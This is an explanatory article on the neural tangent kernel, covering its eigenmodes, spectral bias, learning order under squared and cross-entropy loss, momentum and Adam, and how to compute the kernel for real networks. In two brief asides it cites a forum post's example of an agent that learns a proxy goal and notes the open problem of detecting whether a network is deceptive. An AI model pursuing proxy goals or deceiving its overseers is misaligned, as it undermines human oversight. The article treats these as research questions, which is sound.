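# Reading a neural network's implicit bias from the eigenvectors of its tangent kernel before training

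## What is the neural tangent kernel, and why does it exist before training?

The neural tangent kernel, or tangent kernel, is a function of two inputs to a neural network. It measures how much a small training step on one input changes the network's output on the other. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced it to describe training in terms of a network's outputs instead of its weights. Computing it requires an architecture, a set of weights and some inputs, but no labels or training, so researchers can do it while the weights are still random. The kernel's eigenvectors are patterns across the data, and its eigenvalues predict which of those patterns the network will learn quickly and which it will hardly learn.

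### How a step on one input moves the output on another

A neural network is a function $f(x;\theta)$ that takes an input $x$, such as the pixels of an image, and a long list $\theta$ of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights using a fixed dataset, and the weights then stay fixed when the network is used on new inputs. The gradient of the output with respect to the weights, $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)$, has one entry per weight, which gives how fast the output on $x$ changes as that weight increases. This gradient exists at every input even before training, when the weights are still random.

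Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most reduces a loss, a score for how far the outputs miss their targets. For one example $x$ with target $y$ and the squared loss $\tfrac12(f(x)-y)^2$, the step changes the weights by $-\eta\,(f(x)-y)\,\nabla_\theta f(x)$. Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $f(x)-y$ is the residual, the difference between the current output and the target. The same step also moves the output at every other input $x'$, by approximately

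$$\Delta f(x') \approx -\eta\,\big(f(x)-y\big)\,K(x',x), \qquad K(x',x)=\nabla_\theta f(x')\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x).$$

The inner product $K$ is the tangent kernel. It multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If the outputs for two inputs depend on the same weights in the same way, their kernel value is large, and correcting one output also shifts the other in the same direction.

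The two-weight model $f(x)=a+bx$ illustrates this. Its gradient with respect to the weights is $(1,x)$, so $K(x',x)=1+x'x$. Suppose the output at $x=1$ is too low by 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. One step raises $a$ and $b$ by 0.1 each. The output then rises by 0.2 at 1 and by 0.3 at 2, stays the same at −1, and falls by 0.1 at −2. These changes are 0.1 times the kernel values $K(x',1)$, which are 2, 3, 0 and −1 and can be computed before seeing any targets.

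### From a table of influences to modes

On a dataset of $n$ inputs the kernel values fill an $n\times n$ table, the kernel matrix. For the straight-line model and the inputs −1, 0 and 1 it is

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\1&1&1\\0&1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

A pattern over the dataset is a list with one number per input, such as the residuals. A training step on all the examples at once multiplies the residuals by this matrix and by $\eta$, then subtracts the result from the outputs. Multiplying by the matrix changes the shape of most patterns, but it only rescales an eigenvector, by a factor called its eigenvalue.

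The matrix above has eigenvectors (1, 1, 1), (−1, 0, 1) and (1, −2, 1), with eigenvalues 3, 2 and 0. An error that is the same at all three points shrinks fastest. An error in the slope shrinks more slowly, and a bend never shrinks, because no choice of $a$ and $b$ makes a straight line bend. Any other residual is a sum of these three patterns, and each part decays exponentially at its own rate. An eigenvector and its eigenvalue are together called a mode. Every tangent kernel matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, and none of its eigenvalues is negative, because its entries are inner products.

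Jacot and colleagues computed the top modes for a network 10,000 units wide on 512 MNIST images of handwritten digits. The first three eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first mode was almost constant across the images, so in a network with that kernel, an error in the overall level of the outputs shrinks about 42 times as fast as an error shaped like the second mode.

An eigenvector has values only at the points in the dataset, while a forecast about new data needs a function defined everywhere. The textbook account is by Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*. An eigenfunction $\phi$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ satisfies

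$$\int K(x',x)\,\phi(x)\,p(x)\,dx=\lambda\,\phi(x'),$$

where $p$ is the probability distribution of the inputs. This is the eigenvector condition again, with an average over the whole distribution in place of a sum over a sample. For inputs drawn from $p$, each matrix eigenvalue divided by $n$ approaches the corresponding $\lambda$ as the sample grows, and at a given sample size one should expect better estimates of the large eigenvalues than of the small ones. One more multiplication by the kernel, a procedure called the Nyström method, extends an eigenvector from the sample to any new input.

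Because the integral contains $p$, the modes depend on both the network and the input distribution. Changing the three inputs of the straight-line model to 1, 2 and 3 turns its top mode from a constant into an upward slope, with an eigenvalue of about 16.6, compared with 0.36 for the next mode. The modes don't depend on the labels, so a network has the same modes on a set of photographs whether the task is to tell cats from dogs or day from night.

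### What width does to the kernel

The straight-line model's kernel contains no weights, but real networks multiply weights together, which makes their kernels depend on them. The smallest example is $f(x)=uvx$, with gradient $(vx,ux)$ and kernel $(u^2+v^2)\,x'x$. If both weights start at 1 and training raises the slope $uv$ to 4, both weights end at 2 and the kernel grows fourfold. The initial kernel also depends on the initial weights. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) derives the tangent kernel and lists the same problems: it depends on every parameter, it changes during training, and it is random because the initial weights are random.

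Widening the network makes its kernel nearly the same for every random draw of the weights and nearly constant during training. A wide version of the small model sums $n$ copies of it and divides by $\sqrt n$, giving $f(x)=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_i u_i v_i\,x$, with every weight drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Its kernel is $\kappa\,x'x$, where $\kappa$ is the average of $u_i^2+v_i^2$ over the copies. For large $n$, this average is almost always close to its expected value, 2. When training takes very small steps, $\kappa^2-4s^2/n$ stays constant, where $s$ is the slope. If $\kappa$ starts at 2, moving the slope from 1 to 4 raises $\kappa$ to 8 with one copy, but only to about 2.0015 with 10,000 copies. With that many copies, each weight moves very little, but the small movements add up to the same change in slope.

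Jacot and colleagues proved the general version for fully connected networks of any depth, with the same scaling by one over the square root of the width. Their first theorem concerns initialisation. As the hidden layers grow wide, the random kernel converges to a deterministic one. For their choice of scaling, this limit depends only on the depth, the activation function (the nonlinear function that each unit applies) and the variance of the initial weights, and a recursion gives it layer by layer:

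$$\Theta^{(L+1)}=\Theta^{(L)}\,\dot\Sigma^{(L+1)}+\Sigma^{(L+1)}.$$

Here $\Theta^{(L)}$ is the limiting kernel of a network with $L$ layers. $\Sigma$ is the covariance between a random network's outputs at two inputs, and $\dot\Sigma$ is the matching average for the derivative of the activation function. The second term comes from training the last layer and the first term from training the layers below it.

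By the second theorem, the kernel stays at its limiting value over any fixed stretch of training time, provided that the activation function is smooth enough and the total training signal stays bounded, which the squared loss ensures. The smoothness condition excludes the popular ReLU activation, which returns the larger of its input and zero. Jacot and colleagues suspected that only the proof needed this condition, and they used ReLU in their experiments. They trained four-layer networks on a simple regression task, from ten random starts at each width. After 200 steps, the kernels at width 500 had visibly grown, while those at width 10,000 had barely changed.

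The term "neural tangent kernel" refers to two objects. The empirical kernel is computed from the weights of one finite network, so it depends on the random initialization and changes during training. The infinite-width kernel is the fixed limit that the empirical kernel approaches as the network gets wider.

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, described the same limit from the side of the weights. They replaced a network by its first-order Taylor expansion around the initial weights $\theta_0$:

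$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta)=f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

This linearised network is linear in its weights but can still be a highly nonlinear function of its input. The gradient of its output with respect to the weights stays constant during training, so its tangent kernel does too. Under the squared loss, a closed formula uses the initial kernel and outputs to give the network's outputs at any time in training. Lee and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide network, trained with a learning rate below a threshold, stays within a distance of order $1/\sqrt n$ of its linearised version. They also trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST images for $2^{17}$ steps, and found that the relative change in the kernel shrank roughly as $1/n$, as it does in the toy model above.

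The main theorem in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (2026) requires $10^{15}$ to $10^{16}$ neurons for small two-layer examples. This width is sufficient for the proof, but measurements by Lee and colleagues show the kernel settling down at far smaller widths, at least on a small task. Measuring a given network's own kernel is therefore the useful way to check whether it is wide enough. The theory also extends beyond the squared loss. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) identifies conditions under which wide networks stay close to their starting point when they train on classification and other losses.

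### Lazy training and feature learning

Training is called lazy when the weights move so little that the kernel stays nearly constant. The term comes from *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018), which argues that lazy training is caused by the scaling of the model's output rather than by width itself. If almost any smooth model with zero initial output has that output multiplied by a large factor $\alpha$, weight changes of order $1/\alpha$ are enough to reach the targets, and changes that small leave the gradients almost unchanged. The $1/\sqrt n$ scaling in the infinite-width limit has the same effect. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), the scale of the initial weights, the learning rate and the width jointly determine whether a very wide network trains lazily.

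The alternative is feature learning, in which what the hidden layers compute adapts to the task, and the kernel changes with it. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) proved that every infinite-width limit in which training is stable and has some effect either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but not both. The result covers a broad family of ways to scale the initial weights and learning rates with width. They also proposed a scaling, the maximal update parametrisation, under which infinitely wide networks learn features. They illustrated the difference with Word2Vec, a method that learns a vector for each word from text. The vectors for American cities and states stayed essentially random in the tangent-kernel limit, but the two groups separated in the feature-learning limit.

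Yang and Hu called this a "fatal weakness" of the kernel theory as a model of practical networks. Chizat and colleagues had already found that convolutional networks for images performed worse when trained lazily. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) still describes the fixed kernel as elegant but unable to capture feature learning.

St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) suggest in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* that the split between lazy training and feature learning may be too simple. They found that as networks widen, the change in each hidden neuron vanishes but the combined size of the changes does not. This matters less for forecasting than it may seem. The theorem on training still holds, so the kernel and all its modes stay fixed in the infinite-width limit.

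### Implicit bias, and what it would mean to read it early

Neural networks often have far more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. Vardi (2022) points out in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that most of these solutions would do badly on new data, yet gradient-based training tends to find ones that do well. Implicit bias is this tendency of a network and its training method to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, a 2022 forum post, gives an example from AI research in which an agent learns a game where a coin always lies at the end of the level. Going to the coin and going to the end earn identical scores in training, so the implicit bias determines which the agent does once the coin is moved.

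In linear regression, the implicit bias is known exactly. As Vardi explains, gradient descent with small steps ends at the solution closest to the starting weights. Suppose the straight-line model starts from $a=b=0$ and is trained on one example, with target 1 at $x=1$. Infinitely many lines pass through that point, including the flat line at height 1 and the line through the origin. Training ends at the nearest solution, $a=b=\tfrac12$, which gives the line $(1+x)/2$. We can compute the same line from the kernel without training, as $K(x,1)/K(1,1)$.

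A linearised network is a linear regression in its weights, so training finds the smallest weight change that fits the data. The squared size of the change needed to fit a given amount of a mode is proportional to one over the mode's eigenvalue. Modes with small eigenvalues therefore need larger weight changes, as well as being slower to learn. When more than one function fits the data, the one that training finds contains little of these modes.

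Reading the implicit bias before training means using the architecture, the initial weights and the inputs to predict the order in which the network will learn the modes and which solution it will tend to reach among those that fit the training data. Labels are needed only to measure how much of a particular target lies along the fast modes. The prediction is exact for an infinitely wide network in the lazy limit, trained in small steps on the squared loss. For a finite network that learns features, it describes the start of training and is approximate after that.

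The forecast is expressed in terms of the kernel's modes. Those plotted in *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* were mostly sine waves, partly because the inputs were evenly spaced along an interval. The post says nobody yet knows how to express a question such as whether a network is deceptive as a sum of such waves.

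## How do the eigenvalues set the order in which a network learns?

With squared loss and a constant kernel, the error along each mode shrinks exponentially at a rate equal to the mode's eigenvalue. The network therefore removes errors along large-eigenvalue modes first, a tendency known as spectral bias.

### From gradient descent to one equation per mode

Take $n$ training inputs $x_i$ with targets $y_i$ and the loss $\tfrac12\sum_i (f(x_i)-y_i)^2$. Let $r_i=f(x_i)-y_i$ be the residuals. If the steps are very small, training is close to a continuous motion, with time $t$ equal to the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate $\eta$. A step on one example moves the output at any input $x$ by about $-\eta\,r_i\,K(x,x_i)$, so adding up the examples and dividing by $\eta$ gives

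$$\frac{df(x)}{dt}=-\sum_i K(x,x_i)\,r_i.$$

The targets don't move, so at the training inputs this is also the rate of change of the residuals. In matrix form, $dr/dt=-Kr$.

So far the derivation holds for any network, but $K$ changes with the weights. The next step assumes that it stays constant, as it does for a linearised network. Let $v_k$ be an eigenvector of length 1 with eigenvalue $\lambda_k$, and let $c_k=v_k\cdot r$ be the projection of the residuals on it. Because $K$ is symmetric,

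$$\frac{dc_k}{dt}=-v_k\cdot Kr=-\lambda_k c_k,\qquad\text{so}\qquad c_k(t)=e^{-\lambda_k t}\,c_k(0).$$

The $n$ coupled equations have become $n$ separate ones, and error along one mode never leaks into another. The error along a mode halves every $0.69/\lambda_k$ units of time. For the first two modes that Jacot and colleagues computed on MNIST digits, the halving times are about 15 and 640. (They averaged the loss over the images instead of summing it, which divides every eigenvalue by $n$.)

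They also tested the equation on a single mode. They set the target to the network's initial output plus half of the second mode, so the network had only that mode to learn. In theory, the outputs should then move to the target in a straight line, with the remaining distance shrinking in proportion to $e^{-\lambda_2 t}$. They tried widths of 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and the wider networks stayed closer to the line and to the predicted rate. The narrow networks converged faster than predicted, probably because their kernels grew during training. Multiplying a kernel by some factor has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by that factor.

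### Four points on a circle

A small network with a known kernel shows the whole calculation. Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, study the two-layer ReLU network

$$f(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac2m}\sum_{j=1}^m v_j\max(0,\,w_j\cdot x),$$

with $m$ hidden units, no biases and standard normal initial weights. For two inputs of length 1 at an angle $\theta$, the infinite-width kernel has one part from each layer.

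- The output weights $v_j$ contribute twice the average product of a hidden unit's values on the two inputs, which is $[\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta]/\pi$.
- The input weights $w_j$ contribute $2\cos\theta$ times the probability that a random unit is active on both inputs. A unit is active on half of all directions, and two such halves overlap in a fraction $(\pi-\theta)/2\pi$ of them, so this part is $(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta/\pi$.

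Their sum is

$$K(\theta)=\frac{\sin\theta+2(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}.$$

Now place four training inputs on the unit circle, 90 degrees apart. The kernel value is 2 between a point and itself, $1/\pi\approx0.318$ between neighbours and 0 between opposite points:

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}2&0.318&0&0.318\\0.318&2&0.318&0\\0&0.318&2&0.318\\0.318&0&0.318&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1, 1, 1) gives $2+2\times0.318\approx2.64$ in every position, so the constant pattern is an eigenvector. The other modes can be checked the same way.

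| Pattern on the four points | Eigenvalue | Share of the residual left at time 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2.64 | 0.07 |
| Cosine (1, 0, −1, 0) | 2 | 0.14 |
| Sine (0, 1, 0, −1) | 2 | 0.14 |
| Alternating (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1.36 | 0.26 |

The network learns the constant first and the alternating pattern last. The differences are modest with only four points, but the eigenvalues on the whole circle are much more spread out.

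Kalvankar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, leaves out the factor of 2 under the square root. This halves every eigenvalue and doubles every learning time, but doesn't change the order. Kalvankar's network also has trainable biases that start at zero. In the normalisation used here, they add $(\pi-\theta)/\pi$ to the kernel. The four eigenvalues become 4.64, 3, 3 and 1.36, so the biases speed up every mode except the alternating one.

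### How large a step can be

With steps of finite size, each step multiplies the error along a mode by $1-\eta\lambda_k$. The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1. For every mode with a positive eigenvalue to shrink, the learning rate must satisfy

$$\eta<\frac{2}{\lambda_{\max}},$$

which is 0.76 for the four points. Above this limit, the constant error changes sign and grows at every step.

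The usual order can fail well below the limit. At a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies the errors in the constant, the two waves and the alternating pattern by 0.74, 0.80 and 0.86, so they shrink in the expected order. At 0.5 the factors are −0.32, 0 and 0.32, so the waves' errors vanish in one step and the other two shrink equally fast. At 0.7 they are −0.85, −0.40 and 0.05, which reverses the order. Larger eigenvalues are guaranteed to give faster learning only if $\eta$ is at most $1/\lambda_{\max}$, which is 0.38 here.

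Lee and colleagues' theorem on wide networks requires a learning rate below $2/(\lambda_{\min}+\lambda_{\max})$, which is 0.5 in this example. Below that threshold, the network always learns the mode with the smallest eigenvalue most slowly.

The largest eigenvalue limits the step size, so the smallest determines how many steps training takes. At $\eta=1/\lambda_{\max}$, cutting the slowest-shrinking part of the error to about a third takes roughly $\lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min}$ steps. Jacot and colleagues noticed this problem on MNIST when giving the biases ten times more influence widened the gap between the first two eigenvalues about tenfold and made training harder.

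### Why the target matters as well

The eigenvalues give the speed of each mode, but not how much of it the network has to learn. That depends on the projection of the initial residual. The loss combines the two:

$$L(t)=\tfrac12\sum_k c_k(0)^2\,e^{-2\lambda_k t}.$$

If the four-point network starts with zero output, training to time 1 leaves 0.5% of the loss when all the targets are 1, but 6.5% when they alternate between 1 and −1, even though the network, inputs and initial loss are the same. If the target is instead ten times the constant pattern plus the alternating pattern, the constant part of the error stays larger than the alternating part until about time 1.8, even though it shrinks faster. Spectral bias describes what fraction of each mode the network has learned, so the largest remaining error can still lie along a fast mode.

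The projections must also be onto the kernel's own modes. Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning*, trained five models to solve a discretised Poisson equation, which turns a pattern of forces along a line into a smoother solution. In the fully connected nonlinear network, each kernel mode mixed many frequencies, so no single frequency had its own learning rate. Above the lowest frequencies, the network's errors were about the same size at every frequency. The true solution fades as frequency rises, so the relative error grew, which looked like slow learning of high frequencies.

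A network can also learn an unreliable pattern first because that pattern has a large eigenvalue. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, studied datasets such as Waterbirds, in which 95% of the waterbirds in the training images appear against water. They proved for linear networks that patterns tied to large clusters of data have large eigenvalues. Their formula gives eigenvalues of 1.05 and 0.15 for two clusters that hold 95% and 5% of the data, with perpendicular centres at distance 1 from the origin and a variance of 0.1, so the network would learn the majority pattern seven times as fast. In experiments with real images, shortcuts such as the background predicted the labels less well than the intended features did, but aligned more closely with the eigenfunctions that have the largest eigenvalues.

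### Stopping early

By time $t$, the network has learned a fraction $1-e^{-\lambda_k t}$ of mode $k$. This fraction is close to 1 when $\lambda_k$ is far above $1/t$, and about $\lambda_k t$ when it is far below. Stopping early therefore leaves the slow modes mostly unlearned. With the MNIST eigenvalues, a network stopped at time 100 would have learned 99% of the first mode, 10% of the second and 7.5% of the third. No stopping time separates the modes as cleanly in the four-point example, because its eigenvalues are close together.

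Jacot and colleagues saw this difference in speed as a reason to stop training early, because the slow eigenvectors are typically the noisier ones. Independent random errors in the labels have the same expected size along every eigenvector, while many natural targets lie mostly along the fast ones, so stopping early removes more noise than signal. But the network still fits noise along the fast eigenvectors as quickly as signal, and stopping early also loses any real pattern along the slow ones.

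### Predictions at new inputs

The equation for $df(x)/dt$ also holds at inputs outside the training set. Adding up the changes over time gives the formula derived by Lee and colleagues, here split into modes:

$$f_t(x)=f_0(x)+\sum_k\left(1-e^{-\lambda_k t}\right)\frac{K(x,X)\,v_k}{\lambda_k}\;v_k\cdot\big(y-f_0(X)\big).$$

Here $X$ stands for all the training inputs, $f_0$ is the initial output, and the sum covers the modes with positive eigenvalues. The fraction is the Nyström extension of the eigenvector to the new input. Each mode's contribution to the output follows the same time course at new inputs as at the training inputs.

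A new input halfway between the first two of the four training points has kernel values of 1.286, 1.286, −0.128 and −0.128 with those points. At this input, the extended constant mode equals 0.88, the cosine and sine modes both equal 0.71, and the alternating mode equals 0. If the target is 1 at the first training point and 0 at the other three, and the initial output is zero, the prediction at the new input is 0.51 at time 1 and approaches 0.57 as training continues.

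A random network rarely starts at zero. Its initial output has two effects: it changes how much of each mode the network has to learn, and it leaves a trace at new inputs. If the kernel matrix is invertible, what remains after long training is

$$f_0(x)-K(x,X)K^{-1}f_0(X).$$

Training removes the effect of the initial output at the training inputs but generally not between them. If the initial output is 0.1 at the four training points and 0.2 at the new input, it still contributes about 0.11 to the output at the new input, however long training lasts. Two networks with the same kernel can therefore fit the data equally well and still give different outputs on new inputs. Averaging the outputs of many networks removes most of this difference, because the initial outputs average to zero.

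Jacot and colleagues trained networks of different widths on four points of a circle, with ten random starts at each width. Even at width 50, the spread of the final outputs was close to the infinite-width prediction. Lee and colleagues found that the formula also held during training for the mean and spread of the outputs of 100 networks, each with three hidden layers of 8,192 units.

### Cross-entropy loss

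Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which converts outputs to probabilities and penalises a low probability for the correct label. With two classes labelled 0 and 1, the probability of class 1 is $p=1/(1+e^{-f})$, and the outputs at the training inputs follow

$$\frac{df}{dt}=-K\,(p-y).$$

The kernel is the same as before, but $p$ is not a linear function of $f$, so the equation has no general closed-form solution and Lee and colleagues solve it numerically. While the outputs are near zero, $p$ is approximately $\tfrac12+f/4$. With this approximation, the equation matches the one for squared loss with targets of 2 and −2 and every eigenvalue divided by four, so the order of learning is the same early in training.

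Later in training, examples that the network already classifies confidently respond less to further training. If confidence varies between examples, the modes start to mix. The error also stops shrinking exponentially and falls roughly in proportion to 1/time. The effect is easy to compute for constant or alternating labels, because each set still lies along a single mode of the four-point kernel. At time 10, the error in the probability is 0.040 for the constant labels and 0.076 for the alternating ones, which is 1.9 times as large. Under the squared loss, it would be about 340,000 times as large. The modes are learned in the same order under both losses, but the eigenvalues have much more effect on the gap between them under the squared loss.

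The constant-kernel assumption also fails eventually. A finite output never gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so the outputs keep growing during training. Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, proved that the kernel of a finite ReLU network, however wide, moves away from the infinite-width kernel if training never stops. If the kernel stayed close to that limit, the weights would have to grow without bound, and the kernel could not then stay constant. The approximation may still hold for a fixed training time. Lee and colleagues observed that wider networks stayed close to their linearised versions for longer under this loss.

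### Momentum and Adam

Momentum adds a fraction $\beta$ of the previous step to each new one. The kernel and its eigenvectors are unchanged, and for the squared loss each mode still has its own equation:

$$c_k^{\text{next}}=(1+\beta-\eta\lambda_k)\,c_k-\beta\,c_k^{\text{previous}}.$$

With momentum $\beta$, the error in slow modes shrinks about $1/(1-\beta)$ times as fast as it does without momentum, or ten times as fast for the common choice $\beta=0.9$. The network still learns these modes in order of eigenvalue. The error in fast modes oscillates, and the oscillations shrink by a factor of $\sqrt\beta$ per step whatever the eigenvalue. With $\beta=0.9$, this applies to all stable modes with $\eta\lambda_k$ above 0.0026, so the network learns them at about the same speed. Momentum also raises the step-size limit to $2(1+\beta)/\lambda_{\max}$.

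Adam, a standard optimiser for large networks, changes the kernel itself. It keeps a running average $s_i$ of each weight's squared gradient and divides that weight's step by $\sqrt{s_i}+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small stabilising constant. Ainslie and colleagues put this division inside the kernel:

$$K_{\text{Adam}}(x',x)=\sum_i\frac{\partial_i f(x')\,\partial_i f(x)}{\sqrt{s_i}+\epsilon}.$$

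Here $\partial_i f$ is the derivative with respect to weight $i$. While the $s_i$ and the gradients change little, the errors still decay exponentially, but along the eigenvectors of this new kernel. The order of learning can therefore differ from the one given by the tangent kernel. For the straight-line model $a+bx$ on the inputs −1, 0 and 1, the tangent kernel has eigenvalue 3 for the constant and 2 for the slope. If Adam's division makes the steps in $b$ twice as large as those in $a$, the ratio of these eigenvalues becomes 3 to 4, and the model learns the slope first. The eigenvalue for the bend is still 0.

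The new kernel is harder to compute in advance, because the $s_i$ depend on past gradients and hence on the labels. Ainslie and colleagues measured it over the last steps of training and found the remaining errors concentrated along its small-eigenvalue directions. The kernel can be approximated at the start of training, because Adam then behaves like sign descent, according to *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022). Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient. With one example per step, its kernel is the inner product of one input's gradient with the signs of the other's. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) shows that this formula fails for larger batches, because the sign of a sum is not the sum of the signs.

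Adam can also reach a different solution from gradient descent. Rotating the coordinates of the weights leaves the tangent kernel unchanged, because it is an inner product, but can change Adam's kernel. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) compared the two optimisers on four hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths per pixel. The distance between Adam's solutions and those of gradient descent was hundreds to thousands of times the distance between two gradient-descent runs with different step sizes.

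It is less clear how much of the usual learning order remains under Adam and Muon, a newer optimiser that evens out the strength of each update across the directions of a weight matrix. *Blockwise Stabilized Adaptive Cubic Regularization with Subsolvers via Recurrence* (2026) states that both still fit low frequencies long before high ones. Other work finds a weaker preference for dominant or simple patterns. In *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), networks trained with Adam learned richer features than those trained with stochastic gradient descent. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) found that an idealised version of Muon learns the strong and weak components of the data at more even rates than gradient descent.

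The learning order can also depend on an optimiser's settings. In the matrix-factorisation models of *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (2026), Adam's constant $\epsilon$ affects how strongly depth holds back small modes. These modes belong to weight matrices, not to the tangent kernel, but the formula above suggests a similar effect. When $\epsilon$ is much larger than every $\sqrt{s_i}$, Adam divides all the steps by nearly the same number, so the network learns in the order the ordinary tangent kernel predicts.

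## How is the eigendecomposition computed for a real network?

The steps for a real network are the same as in the small examples so far, but each gradient has thousands to billions of entries, and a classifier has one output per class. The computation for a small network on 1,000 inputs still fits on a laptop. For larger networks, iterative methods find the leading modes without storing the gradients or the kernel matrix.

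### The procedure

For a network with one output, the steps are as follows.

1. Choose $n$ inputs at random from the data that the network will train on, and preprocess them as in training. Around 1,000 is a practical start.
2. Initialise the network with the scheme and scaling that training will use. Switch off dropout and fix the statistics used by batch normalisation, which otherwise make the output on one input depend on the rest of the batch.
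3. For each input, compute the gradient of the output with respect to every weight. These gradients are the rows of a matrix $J$, the Jacobian.
4. Multiply to get the kernel matrix, $K=JJ^\top$.
5. Decompose $K$ with a routine for symmetric matrices, such as `eigh` in NumPy, and sort the modes from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest.
6. Subtract the initial outputs from the labels and project the difference on each eigenvector, $c_k=v_k\cdot(y-f_0)$.
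7. Repeat with new random weights and a new sample of inputs, to see which modes recur.

For 1,000 images and LeNet, a convolutional network with about 60,000 weights, $J$ takes 240 MB in single precision and $K$ takes 4 MB. Each eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ then gives a training time for its mode. If training averages the squared loss over the $n$ inputs, gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ cuts the error along mode $k$ to about a third in $n/(\eta\lambda_k)$ steps. For 1,000 inputs, an eigenvalue of 50 and a learning rate of 0.1, that is 200 steps.

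### Several outputs and single layers

A network with $C$ outputs has a kernel value for every pair of outputs,

$$K_{ij}(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f_i(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f_j(x'),$$

which measures how a step on output $j$ at $x'$ moves output $i$ at $x$. An eigendecomposition needs an ordinary matrix, and there are three common ways to get one.

- The stacked kernel treats every combination of an input and a class as a separate data point. It is an $nC\times nC$ matrix, and the equations for one output apply to it exactly. Each eigenvector gives one number per input and class.
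- A per-class kernel keeps only $K_{cc}$ for one class $c$. It is an $n\times n$ matrix and ignores the effect of training the "dog" output on the "cat" output.
- A summed kernel combines the classes into one $n\times n$ matrix. One version adds up the per-class kernels. Another adds up the outputs first and then takes gradients, which also brings in the terms between classes.

For a very wide network at initialisation, the choice hardly matters, because the terms between classes vanish and the per-class kernels become equal. The stacked kernel then contains the same $n\times n$ block $C$ times, so every eigenvalue appears $C$ times. At practical widths, the terms between classes are often large. Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2022) found this in *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* for four architectures on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small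 photographs in ten classes.

The kernel also splits by layer, because an inner product is a sum over weights. For a fully connected layer, let $h$ be the activations entering the layer and $\delta$ the gradient of the network's output with respect to the layer's results. The layer's contribution is

$$K^{(\ell)}(x,x')=\big(h(x)\cdot h(x')\big)\,\big(\delta(x)\cdot\delta(x')\big).$$

The eigenvectors of a single layer's kernel are the modes the network would have if only that layer trained. The layer kernels add up to the full kernel, but their eigenvectors generally differ from the full kernel's. In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) used kernel modes to look for features in trained networks and found that the spectra of a small transformer's layers differed by orders of magnitude. The full kernel mostly reflected the layer with the largest contribution, so Lin analysed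 the layers separately.

### Why the top mode is often nearly constant

In many networks, a training step on any input moves the outputs on all inputs in the same direction. A bias on the output adds 1 to every kernel value. ReLU activations are never negative, so their inner product $h(x)\cdot h(x')$ isn't either. When every entry of a symmetric matrix is positive, all the entries of its top eigenvector have the same sign. If the inputs also have gradients of similar length, that eigenvector is close to constant.

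The constant mode's eigenvalue grows with the size of the dataset. If 1,000 inputs each have a kernel value of 1 with themselves and 0.5 with every other input, the constant mode has eigenvalue $1+999\times0.5=500.5$, and all the other modes have eigenvalue 0.5.

Shukla (2025), in *The Spectral Dimension of NTKs is Constant*, measured how far one mode dominates with the effective rank,

$$r=\frac{\left(\sum_k\lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k\lambda_k^2},$$

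which is 1 if only one eigenvalue is positive and $n$ if all are equal. For convolutional networks of 20 and 56 layers at initialisation, $r$ was between 1.0 and 1.3 on samples of 1,000 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. An effective rank of 1.15 means that the top eigenvalue makes up between 87% and 93% of the total. The measure therefore says very little about the modes that separate one image from another.

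Centring removes the constant mode by subtracting the average gradient over the dataset from each gradient before taking inner products. Subtracting the row and column means from $K$ and adding back the overall mean gives the same result. The constant pattern then has eigenvalue 0, and the remaining modes describe differences between inputs.

The centred matrix is the exact kernel of a different model, one that subtracts its average output over the dataset. For the straight-line model on the inputs 1, 2 and 3, centring replaces the eigenvalues 16.6 and 0.36 with a single positive eigenvalue of 2, for the pattern (−1, 0, 1). Centring makes the patterns easier to read, but the original network's learning speeds have to be calculated from the uncentred kernel.

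### Memory and time

Lin gives the example of a language model with 100 million weights, 1,000 inputs and 100 classes. Storing the gradients alone in single precision, at four bytes per number, would take 40,000 GB.

| Object | Memory |
|---|---|
| Gradients of all 100 outputs | 40,000 GB |
| Gradients of one output | 400 GB |
| Stacked kernel | 40 GB |
| Per-class kernel | 4 MB |

The kernel is far smaller than the gradients that produce it, so a program can compute it in blocks, holding one layer's gradients for a few inputs at a time and summing their inner products.

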